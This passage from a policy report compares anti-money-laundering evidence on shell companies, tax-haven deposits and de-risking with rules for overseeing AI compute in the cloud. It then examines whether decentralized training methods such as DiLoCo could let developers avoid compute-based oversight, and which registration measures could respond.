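The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 requests. The share of requests that led to an offer without identification rose from 8.7% to 10%, and full compliance fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. Differences between the two samples of firms may explain these changes, but compliance showed no sign of improvement after a decade of new rules on company ownership. Many of those rules created public registers that did not verify what owners declared, and the British one listed an owner with an obviously false name and address.

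*Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) reports a companion experiment with 2,161 requests to 1,639 firms. The experiment compared tax havens with developing countries and with members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

| Response to the request | Tax havens | OECD countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 33.5% | 46.6% | 55.5% |
| Refused the business | 6.5% | 12.8% | 10.2% |
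| Required certified photo ID | 36.5% | 13.3% | 9.6% |
| Accepted uncertified photo ID | 18.8% | 14.3% | 16.8% |
| Required no photo ID | 4.8% | 13.1% | 7.9% |

Firms in tax havens were nearly three times as likely to comply fully as firms in the rich countries that had written the rules. Allred and colleagues suggest that the havens had more to lose from being blacklisted by the FATF, because their economies depend on forming companies. The FATF's ratings of how well each country had adopted its standards in law explained less than 4% of the variation in how firms behaved.

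This is fairly encouraging for rules that work through the supply of chips. A Malaysian data center operator depends on Nvidia's products about as much as a small haven depends on its reputation, and the November 2026 rule relies on that dependence. But the experiment also suggests that persuading a government to pass a law isn't enough.

Banks did little better than the incorporation firms at telling risky customers from safe ones. For *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman formed real shell companies, some of which suggested corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, and tried to open accounts for them. They sent more than 15,000 emails to 5,000 banks, according to their published *Replication Data*. The banks treated risky companies only slightly differently from innocuous ones, and the amount of business on offer made no difference. The researchers think banks may simply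 follow routines. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014) reports that the incorporation firms, by contrast, were less compliant when offered a premium.

The money will probably influence a cloud provider negotiating a $500 million contract. For smaller customers, though, the bank results suggest that vaguely telling providers to look harder at risky customers will achieve little, and that regulators should write the standard checklist carefully.

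The experiments also give a way to estimate how much concentration helps. A customer who wants to avoid identification needs only one lenient supplier. Suppose each supplier has a 10% chance of being lenient, independently of the others. The customer then has a 99.5% chance of finding a lenient one among 50 suppliers, but only a 41% chance among five. If close supervision also cuts each supplier's chance of leniency to 2%, these figures fall to 64% with 50 suppliers and 10% with five. This calculation doesn't involve switching costs. It also explains why evasion can be easy when there are thousands of intermediaries, even if a fairly high share of them comply.

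### Deposits that moved to the next haven

When only some intermediaries start sharing information, customers can move their business to the others. In April 2009, the G20 countries told each tax haven to sign at least 12 treaties on exchanging bank information or face sanctions, and by the end of the year the havens had signed more than 300. *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) measured how offshore bank deposits moved after the havens signed these treaties.

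The Bank for International Settlements gave Johannesen and Zucman confidential quarterly data, from the end of 2003 to the middle of 2011, on the deposits that residents of different countries held in 13 tax havens, such as French residents' deposits in Switzerland. They compared pairs of countries that signed a treaty with pairs that did not, controlling for lasting differences between pairs and for worldwide trends such as the financial crisis.

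A treaty reduced the deposits it covered by about 11%. Roughly half of the money in havens probably belonged to companies and others with no tax to evade, so tax evaders may have cut their deposits by about 22%. As a check, Johannesen and Zucman ran the same comparison on deposits that banks hold with one another, which tax treaties should not affect, and found no change.

The total held in havens stayed at about $2.7 trillion. Deposits grew by 60% in Cyprus, which signed two treaties that met the international standard, and fell by 15% in Guernsey, which signed 19. If French residents held $100 billion in havens, with $10 billion of it in a haven that signed a treaty with France, the study's estimates imply that about $1.1 billion would leave that haven. Deposits in the other havens would grow by about 1.2% of $90 billion, which is also about $1.1 billion.

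Havens that already had a treaty with France gained nothing, so the money went to places the new rule did not cover. In secret recordings, a wealth manager and one of France's richest people discussed $160 million in undeclared Swiss accounts. The manager suggested moving the money to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to share information with France.

Most of the money stayed where it was, more likely because the treaties posed little threat than because depositors were locked in. A government could request information only about a named taxpayer whom it already had grounds to suspect. The United States made 894 such requests under its more than 80 tax treaties between 2006 and 2010, whereas a single Swiss bank admitted to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. In the earlier inequality, v was so small for most depositors that even a tiny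 switching cost would have kept them from moving their money.

Displacement was also delayed. Deposits hardly changed in the quarter when countries signed a treaty, but were about 17% lower more than three quarters later. The delay probably reflects the time between signing a treaty and bringing it into force, which was typically three to five quarters, although switching costs would produce a similar delay. Anyone who treats slow switching by AI developers as a sign of lock-in would likewise have to rule out a lag between a rule's adoption and its entry into force.

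Cloud rules under which providers keep identity records until the authority asks for them could have the same weakness as information on request in banking, because the authority can't ask about a developer it has never heard of. Automatic reports above a threshold avoid this problem.

Johannesen and Zucman recommend that all havens sign treaties with all countries, since partial coverage rewards the havens that cooperate least. Their evidence that deposits moved to less cooperative havens is strong but not conclusive. It disappears when they control for everything that changed in each haven from year to year, although the fall in deposits covered by treaties remains. They also studied a weaker system than today's, because more than 100 jurisdictions began exchanging account information automatically in 2017 or soon after.

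Similarly, a country with spare chips and no reporting rule for compute could gain customers each time another country adopts such a rule. Like the least cooperative havens, it would then have a financial reason not to adopt one itself.

### What the rules achieve and what they cost

Nobody knows how much money laundering the bank rules prevent, because launderers hide what they do. In 2019, the FATF's executive secretary, David Lewis, said that the preventive measures expected of banks had a "100% failure rate". The FATF's president complained in 2021 that most banks check whether forms are complete instead of looking for real risks.

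Investigators still find the reports useful. In a survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), 72% of respondents in federal law enforcement had used bank reports from 2015 to 2018 to find new suspects or expand a case, according to regreport.info's *Report outlines key tools law enforcement using to follow, prosecute money laundering* (2020). This does not show that the reports reduced crime. But records that help an agency work out who trained a model would be worth having for AI oversight even if they deterred nobody.

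GAO also estimated that 11 banks and credit unions each spent between about $14,000 and $21 million on these rules in 2018. It found that compliance took about 2% of operating expenses at the three smallest banks and less than 1% at the three largest. Banking Exchange's *The Cost of AML Compliance for US Banks* reports that one large credit union spent nearly 5%, so size was not the only factor. Identity checks made up 29% of compliance costs on average, GAO found.

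These figures suggest that a small cloud provider could survive the cost of compliance. A neocloud that rents out 20,000 chips at $2 an hour earns about $350 million a year. If its operating expenses are similar and it spends 2% of them on compliance, as the smallest banks did, compliance would cost it about $7 million a year. Identity checks alone would cost about $2 million. The earlier example of how screening could raise rivals' costs assumed a $20 million compliance office, which now looks high unless the rules also require detailed monitoring. Eleven banks are a small sample, but compliance does put small firms at a disadvantage, though probably a modest one.

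The evidence doesn't show that large intermediaries comply better than small ones. The shell-company experiments did not compare the two. Findley and colleagues note that every member of the Wolfsberg Group, an association of major international banks, has had a money-laundering or related scandal at some point. In August 2026, FinCEN fined UBS's American brokerage $125 million for willful violations, a record for a broker. An earlier penalty of $14.5 million had evidently not solved the problem. Large banks attract more investigators, which may partly explain their scandals. Even so, an agency that supervised only the hyperscalers could not assume that they were following the rules.

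American bank regulators now propose to focus on "significant or systemic" failures and worry less about isolated ones. That makes sense when a bank handles millions of payments and no single one matters much. But a cloud company might host only three reportable training runs a year, and missing one could be the very failure the rules are meant to prevent.

Cloud providers also depend on some of the same records as banks. Sanneh (2026) reports in *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* that FinCEN made American companies' exemption from the ownership register permanent in August 2026, which ended banks' hopes of a database to check customers against. Cloud providers have lost the use of that database too.

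### Honest customers who are costly to check

Banks can also comply by dropping customers, a practice known as de-risking. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2019) surveyed banks that served money transmitters, businesses that send money abroad for migrants and others. Of the 86 banks that responded, 40 had closed at least one such account between 2014 and 2016 for reasons related to money laundering. A separate GAO report, also called *Bank Secrecy Act*, found that money-laundering risk appeared to be a factor in reduced access to banking along the Mexican border, and recommended that regulators review how banks' worries about the rules affect their willingness to provide services. The Cato Institute's *Understanding Debanking* distinguishes account closures that a government orders from those made because the rules make a customer too troublesome to serve.

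The companion shell-company experiment shows something similar. When an email mentioned legal penalties, the share of firms in tax havens that required certified ID fell from 39.8% to 23.6%, and the share that never replied rose from 34.8% to 45.3%. Firms that would otherwise have followed the rules apparently chose to avoid the customer instead.

A cloud provider would face the same choice with a start-up whose investors include several offshore funds. Suppose the start-up rents 100 chips at $2 an hour each, about $1.75 million a year, and a fifth of this is profit. If there is a 1% chance that the provider has misjudged the owners and will be fined $50 million, the expected fine is $500,000 against a profit of $350,000, so the provider drops the customer. It would keep a customer with 10,000 chips, which brings in $35 million of profit, so the rule would drive away the customer that matters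 less to AI safety.

Setting the fine as a multiple of what the customer pays would largely remove this problem, and would also deter a provider from shielding its largest customer. If the fine were five times the customer's yearly payments, the provider's expected fine for the small start-up would be $88,000, and the start-up would again be worth serving. A high threshold for the duty also helps, because few customers above it would be too small to justify a proper check.

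Lock-in makes de-risking worse, because a start-up that has built its software around one cloud suffers more when that cloud turns it away through no fault of its own. The start-up may then go to a less careful supplier, which is displacement even though it never objected to oversight.

### Where compute differs from money

Hong Kong's gain from the shift in offshore deposits between 2007 and 2011 equaled about 2.5% of all haven deposits, or some $65 billion, and its banks did not have to build anything to accept the money. An operator that wants to take in a developer using 60,000 H100s has to obtain the chips and find about 84 megawatts of power. As long as both are scarce, rules that cover only some countries should displace AI training much less than they displaced deposits. This protection is temporary, because once a country has built data centers for customers who left, the capacity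 stays there, and long leases like those in Southeast Asia may keep the customers there too.

Compute oversight also has the advantage of involving fewer intermediaries, at least for the largest runs. Interconnected compared the more than 4,000 banks in America with the seven cloud companies it considered relevant to AI. It added that the big cloud companies already know a lot about compliance because they serve banks. The advantage is smaller at a threshold as low as the November 2026 rule's.

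Compute-based oversight would also involve far fewer customers than bank identity checks do. Banks and brokers open millions of corporate accounts a year and can spend little time on each, which may be why they fall back on routines. A cloud provider has few enough large customers to check each one carefully. Most of those customers are also doing something legal. A tax evader who is reported may lose a fortune or go to prison, whereas a developer that complies with a reporting rule loses some privacy and staff time, so fewer developers should be willing to spend heavily to avoid the rule.

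Banking has more developed oversight institutions than compute does. The FATF has spent more than 35 years persuading countries to adopt the same basic rules, and bank examiners have long experience recognizing bad compliance programs. Compute has no comparable international standard. Egan and Heim propose building the American expertise inside the Department of Commerce, whose export office is already stretched. The bank record suggests that common rules are not enough without inspection, so a new compute authority should probably send providers test orders under false names, as the researchers did.

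Dependence on a single customer is also a greater problem in compute than in banking, because a bank rarely needs any one depositor as much as Microsoft needs OpenAI. The finding that banks ignored the size of the reward comes from ordinary new accounts, so we shouldn't expect it to hold for a customer that important.

Google, Meta and xAI own the data centers where they train, whereas few tax evaders own the bank that would have to report them. The closest banking parallel to overseeing these companies is the supervision of banks themselves, in which examiners inspect a bank's own books and can ask for records on the spot.

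## Whether training can move outside large data centers

Cloud reporting, chip licenses and cluster declarations all depend on large training runs happening somewhere an authority can find, either in a cloud company's data center or in the developer's own. Authorities could safely assume this when a run needed all its chips in one place. But groups of volunteers and start-ups have now trained models with tens of billions of weights on machines connected over the ordinary internet. The largest of these models is still far behind the frontier. If that gap closed, a developer could leave the cloud market, and supervising cloud companies would reveal little about what it was training.

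### Why training needs fast links

One chip would take centuries to train a large model, so developers divide the work. In the simplest method, data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the text. At every step, each group calculates a gradient, a set of proposed changes with one number for each weight in the model. The groups then average their gradients and apply the same change to every copy. Other methods split the model itself across chips, which must exchange intermediate results several times within each step.

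Data centers have special networks for this traffic. Chips in the same server can exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, and servers can exchange tens (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026, in *Agora*). A good home connection is about a thousand times slower than the link between servers. The chips also have to keep in step, so one slow or broken chip holds up all the others. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours.

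Suppose that two sites train a model with 10 billion weights over a link of one gigabit per second. At two bytes per weight, the gradient is 20 gigabytes. A site needs 160 seconds to send it and another 160 to receive the averaged result. If each step takes 20 seconds of computing, 100 steps look like this:

| | Exchange at every step | Exchange at every hundredth step |
|---|---|---|
| Data each site sends and receives | 4,000 GB | 40 GB |
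| Time spent computing | 33 minutes | 33 minutes |
| Time spent waiting for data | 8.9 hours | 5.3 minutes |
| Share of time spent computing | 6% | 86% |

Over a 400-gigabit-per-second data center link, each exchange would take 0.8 seconds, so there would be little reason to skip any.

### DiLoCo and its successors

Skipping 99 exchanges out of 100 helps only if the model still learns properly. The copies drift apart between exchanges, and simple ways of recombining them produce a much worse model. Google DeepMind largely solved this problem in 2023 with DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication" training), which built on earlier work on infrequent averaging.

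DiLoCo uses two optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into changes to the weights. Each site trains its own copy with an ordinary inner optimizer for H steps. The sites then compare their copies with the weights they all started from, and an outer optimizer updates the shared model:

Δ = (1/M) × the sum over all M sites of (θ_old − θ_m)

θ_new = OuterOpt(θ_old, Δ)

Here θ_old is the set of weights at the last exchange, and θ_m is the set that site m has reached since then. The outer optimizer treats the average difference, Δ, as a gradient. It also has momentum, meaning it carries forward part of its earlier changes. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that this gave much better models than simply averaging the copies.

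The original experiments trained for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). However, the loss grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, a run across 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single-site run to produce an equally good model.

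Later methods reduce the amount of data in each exchange. Sites can send each number with fewer digits, or send only the largest changes and save the rest for a later round. They can also send the model a piece at a time while they keep computing, which avoids much of the waiting.

Early versions of DiLoCo still made every site wait for the slowest one. In Decoupled DiLoCo, published by Google in April 2026, a central program combines updates from whichever sites are ready, giving more weight to those that have processed more text. A site that breaks down can rejoin later. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters on eight separate groups of chips, and the models matched conventionally trained ones on text and image tests.

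Google also trained a 12-billion-weight model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that this was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization. In a simulation with eight data centers, its method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, while conventional synchronization needed 198.

Google's main motives are reliability and using idle or older chips. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, Google's system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional system that could drop broken chips. Large developers therefore have reasons to improve these methods even if they never face reporting requirements.

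Researchers are also trying to reduce the loss in model quality from adding sites. *SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy et al., November 2026) describes a method in which each site contacts more of the others as the network grows but sends each of them only a small part of the model. Quality declined less with this method than when sites exchanged full copies.

### The runs so far

The table lists the main public runs that connected separate owners over the internet. Compute is six operations per weight per token of text.

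| Model | Weights | Compute (FLOP) | Sites or contributors | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 groups, 112 H100s | 82% of time spent computing |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved contributors only | Not given |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | About 17 groups at a time, at least eight B200s each | 94.5% of time spent computing |
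| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 machines, mostly with consumer chips | 63% of a central H100 cluster's output per unit of computing capacity |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such run. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and at least 70 participants did over the course of the run. Each participant trained alone for 30 steps, about 20 minutes, and then spent 70 seconds exchanging results. Compression cut the data in each exchange more than 146-fold.

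The run took about 80 days, judging by the batch sizes and timings that Lidin and colleagues report. At the same rate, the network would have needed about four and a half years to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and 46 years to reach 10^26. The model scored about as well on standard tests as Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was released in 2023 and trained on nearly twice as much text. That is a good result for a network of volunteers, but Covenant-72B is still years behind the frontier.

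Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest decentralized training runs used about a thousandth of the compute of xAI's Grok 4. The gap is smaller for some newer models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, which is about 210 times the compute of Covenant-72B, a model trained in a decentralized run. Anthropic's better algorithms and data account for much of the remaining difference in capability.

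The compute used in decentralized training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against roughly fivefold for frontier runs. Epoch AI calculates that decentralized training would catch up around mid-2031 if both rates continued. It expects the small companies involved to run short of hardware before they reach technical limits. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, had enough raw capacity at its peak to perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, although its machines were not doing AI work. The Bitcoin network's equipment cost about $30 billion, which would buy enough AI hardware for a frontier run.

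Decentralized training runs are much closer to fixed legal thresholds than to the frontier. If their compute grows 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B's level, a decentralized run would pass 10^25 FLOP in spring 2027 and 10^26 around the end of that year. That growth may not continue. Pluralis-8B, which Avraham and colleagues described in July, used about a twentieth as much compute as Covenant-72B, although its developers had the harder aim of training on consumer hardware. Prime Intellect, which developed INTELLECT-1, trained its larger INTELLECT-3 in a central cluster.

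### One company's sites and many people's machines

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) argue that policy debates confuse what they call distributed training, in which one company coordinates a run across several of its own data centers, with decentralized training, in which many owners pool their hardware with nobody in charge. The two use similar techniques but have very different consequences for oversight.

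Large developers already train across several data centers, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5, mainly because power at each site is limited. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing networks to join sites in different regions. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI sketches a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, but expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first.

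Ten one-gigawatt sites are about as easy to find as one ten-gigawatt site, because each needs a grid connection, permits and a very large building. Deciding what counts as one cluster is harder. As Ansari notes, the 2023 US order applied to clusters with internal links faster than 100 gigabits per second. The links between Google's four regions ran at 5 gigabits per second or less, so a similar rule would treat each region as a separate cluster, even though all four trained the same model.

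The test in the export rule of November 2026 is instead whether data centers can share resources and balance work as a unified whole. This plainly covers a product like the one described in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026), which joins two data centers 83 kilometers apart and presents them to customers as one cluster. It is less clear whether the test covers sites that work alone for half an hour at a time. A reporting rule could avoid the question by counting all the hardware that contributes to the same model.

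Training on hardware pooled from many owners could be much harder to oversee. A server with eight B200s uses about as much electricity as a dozen homes, so it would not stand out in satellite images or utility records. The training doesn't need a cloud company, and no single owner has enough chips to attract attention. Kryś and colleagues also worry that nobody could shut down a fully decentralized run, because the network would keep going when any one machine left. Pluralis-8B kept training even though machines left 607 times during the run.

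Existing projects are much easier to trace than that. They recruit in public, and Lidin and colleagues coordinated Covenant-72B through a public blockchain. Its participants exchanged their results through Cloudflare's commercial storage service. Pluralis ran a central program that decided which machines could join its run. An authority that wanted to question or stop either project would have known whom to contact. In 2025, Kryś and colleagues found no fully decentralized training system, though some companies were aiming for full decentralization.

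The law would also have to decide who the developer is. California's duties fall on the company that trains a model, but each Pluralis contributor held only one section of the model, and by design no participant ever had all the weights. The obvious candidate is the company that wrote the software and let the machines join. If nobody filled that role, the authority might have to place those duties on whoever offered the finished model to the public.

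Later stages of training are easier to spread across scattered hardware than pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model may generate a thousand attempts for every update to its weights, and the machines that generate them need to send back only text and scores. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way for INTELLECT-2, according to Epoch AI's 2025 analysis. If developers keep shifting compute to reinforcement learning, more of their work could move out of large clusters, even if pretraining stays there.

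Kryś and colleagues still see some use for controls on compute. A training run over the internet needs at least as many chips as before, and usually more, so chip export controls remain relevant. They expect the largest companies to stay ahead because they can adopt the same techniques and afford better hardware. They also see benefits in pooled training, which could let people contribute private data without handing it over and could spread control of AI beyond a few firms.

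### What lock-in can still do

A developer that trains entirely on scattered machines has left the cloud market, so that market's concentration no longer makes the developer easier to oversee. Lock-in can discourage developers from leaving, but only by adding to the cost. Rahman estimates in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) that the hardware to train on clusters below a proposed registration limit would cost about $1.6 million for a run of 10^24 FLOP, $31 million for 10^25 and $3.8 billion for 10^26.

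Renting chips for an ordinary run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $165 million at the earlier price of $2 per chip-hour. The modeled hardware costs about 23 times as much at that size, nearly twice as much at 10^25, and about the same at 10^24. This comparison is rough because an owner can reuse or sell the hardware, but it suggests that inefficiency deters very large hidden runs far more than a cloud contract could. Adding the $30 million switching cost from the earlier example would raise the cost of leaving by less than 1% at 10^26.

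At 10^25, the same switching cost would roughly double the bill. Lock-in could therefore matter to a mid-sized developer with most of its budget committed to one cloud, but a larger developer could keep its contract for other work and pay only for the additional hardware.

The expected penalty matters more here, because a developer that broke a registration law would risk prosecution. The authority can raise the chance of catching violators without making any developer more dependent on a cloud company.

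### Proposed answers

The most direct response is to require clusters to be registered regardless of who owns them, much as the 2023 US order did for very large ones. Ansari notes that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' own figures for training compute, with no independent technical way to check them. With a register, an authority would at least know where the computing capacity was.

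The size limit is difficult to choose. The treaty proposal that Rahman examines would register clusters thousands of times smaller than the 2023 order did, which would include many universities and ordinary businesses. The authority could ask small owners for little more than their name, address and chip count, and inspect them only if something looked wrong.

Rahman also recommends that registration limits cover memory as well as speed. A site needs enough memory to hold its copy or part of the model, so hardware that is useful for training large models can fall below a limit based on speed alone. Adding a memory limit would raise the modeled cost of an unregistered 10^25 FLOP run by about half. Most research workstations and single servers would still fall below the limit.

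Chip tracking would extend the comparison of owners' declarations with manufacturers' deliveries by also requiring owners to report when they sell or scrap an AI chip. This works particularly well against scattered training, which is less efficient and therefore requires more chips.

The register would have to be fairly complete. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the world had AI chips equivalent to 15.7 million H100s. If a register missed 1% of them, the missing chips could complete about four training runs of 10^26 FLOP each in 90 days at ordinary data center efficiency, although a single developer might not control them all. A chip's rough location could also be verified by timing its responses to signals from known servers, but most chips already in use were not built for this.

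A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on AI hardware also leaves financial records with suppliers, lenders and tax authorities. If it has registered few chips, investigators could ask why. As in banking, such records are probably more useful for investigating a company already under suspicion than for finding an unknown one.

A scattered operation also needs more people to buy, install and repair its equipment, and any of them might report it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports. A bill that passed the Senate in 2026, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would offer similar rewards for reporting violations of chip export rules. Rahman suggests extending the idea to unauthorized training runs and adding short-notice inspections, but expects whistleblower programs to work well against private companies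 and poorly against governments, whose employees the programs may not be able to reach.

Rahman advises against capping internet speeds or monitoring internet traffic. Caps would burden many innocent people, and traffic monitoring would probably catch few determined violators.

### What small runs cannot establish

Nobody has publicly trained a frontier model on scattered hardware, so estimates of how well it would work are extrapolations. Rahman's main efficiency figures come from experiments on models with at most 16 billion weights, using at most 16 copies of the model. Rahman applies these figures to models 10 to 300 times larger and to up to 250 times as many copies. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the exact figures very uncertain, particularly above 10^26 FLOP. Some assumptions, such as an unlimited supply of good training data, also favor the developer.

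Google's evidence has a similar limitation. Google only simulated training with more than a million chips, and its real experiments used thousands. The largest experiment that Douillard, Rush and colleagues describe in detail, with 5 billion weights and a trillion tokens, used about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. The results at that size are encouraging, and DiLoCo's penalty seems to shrink as models grow. But a penalty too small to notice in a 9-billion-weight model could still cost tens of millions of dollars in a frontier run.

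Comparisons between finished models are also imprecise. Covenant-72B and LLaMA-2-70B were trained on different text, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled. Covenant-72B also had a simpler design than many current frontier models, which activate only part of the network for each token and use much more compute for reinforcement learning. Some of these differences would make training over slow links harder, and others would make it easier.

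The public runs provide even less evidence about evasion. Their organizers wanted attention and faced no reporting duty, so they had no reason to hide and no authority was looking for them. The runs also don't show what Google or another large developer has achieved privately across its own sites. A registration rule would provide some of that information by requiring those companies to report which of their data centers they had used to train the same model.
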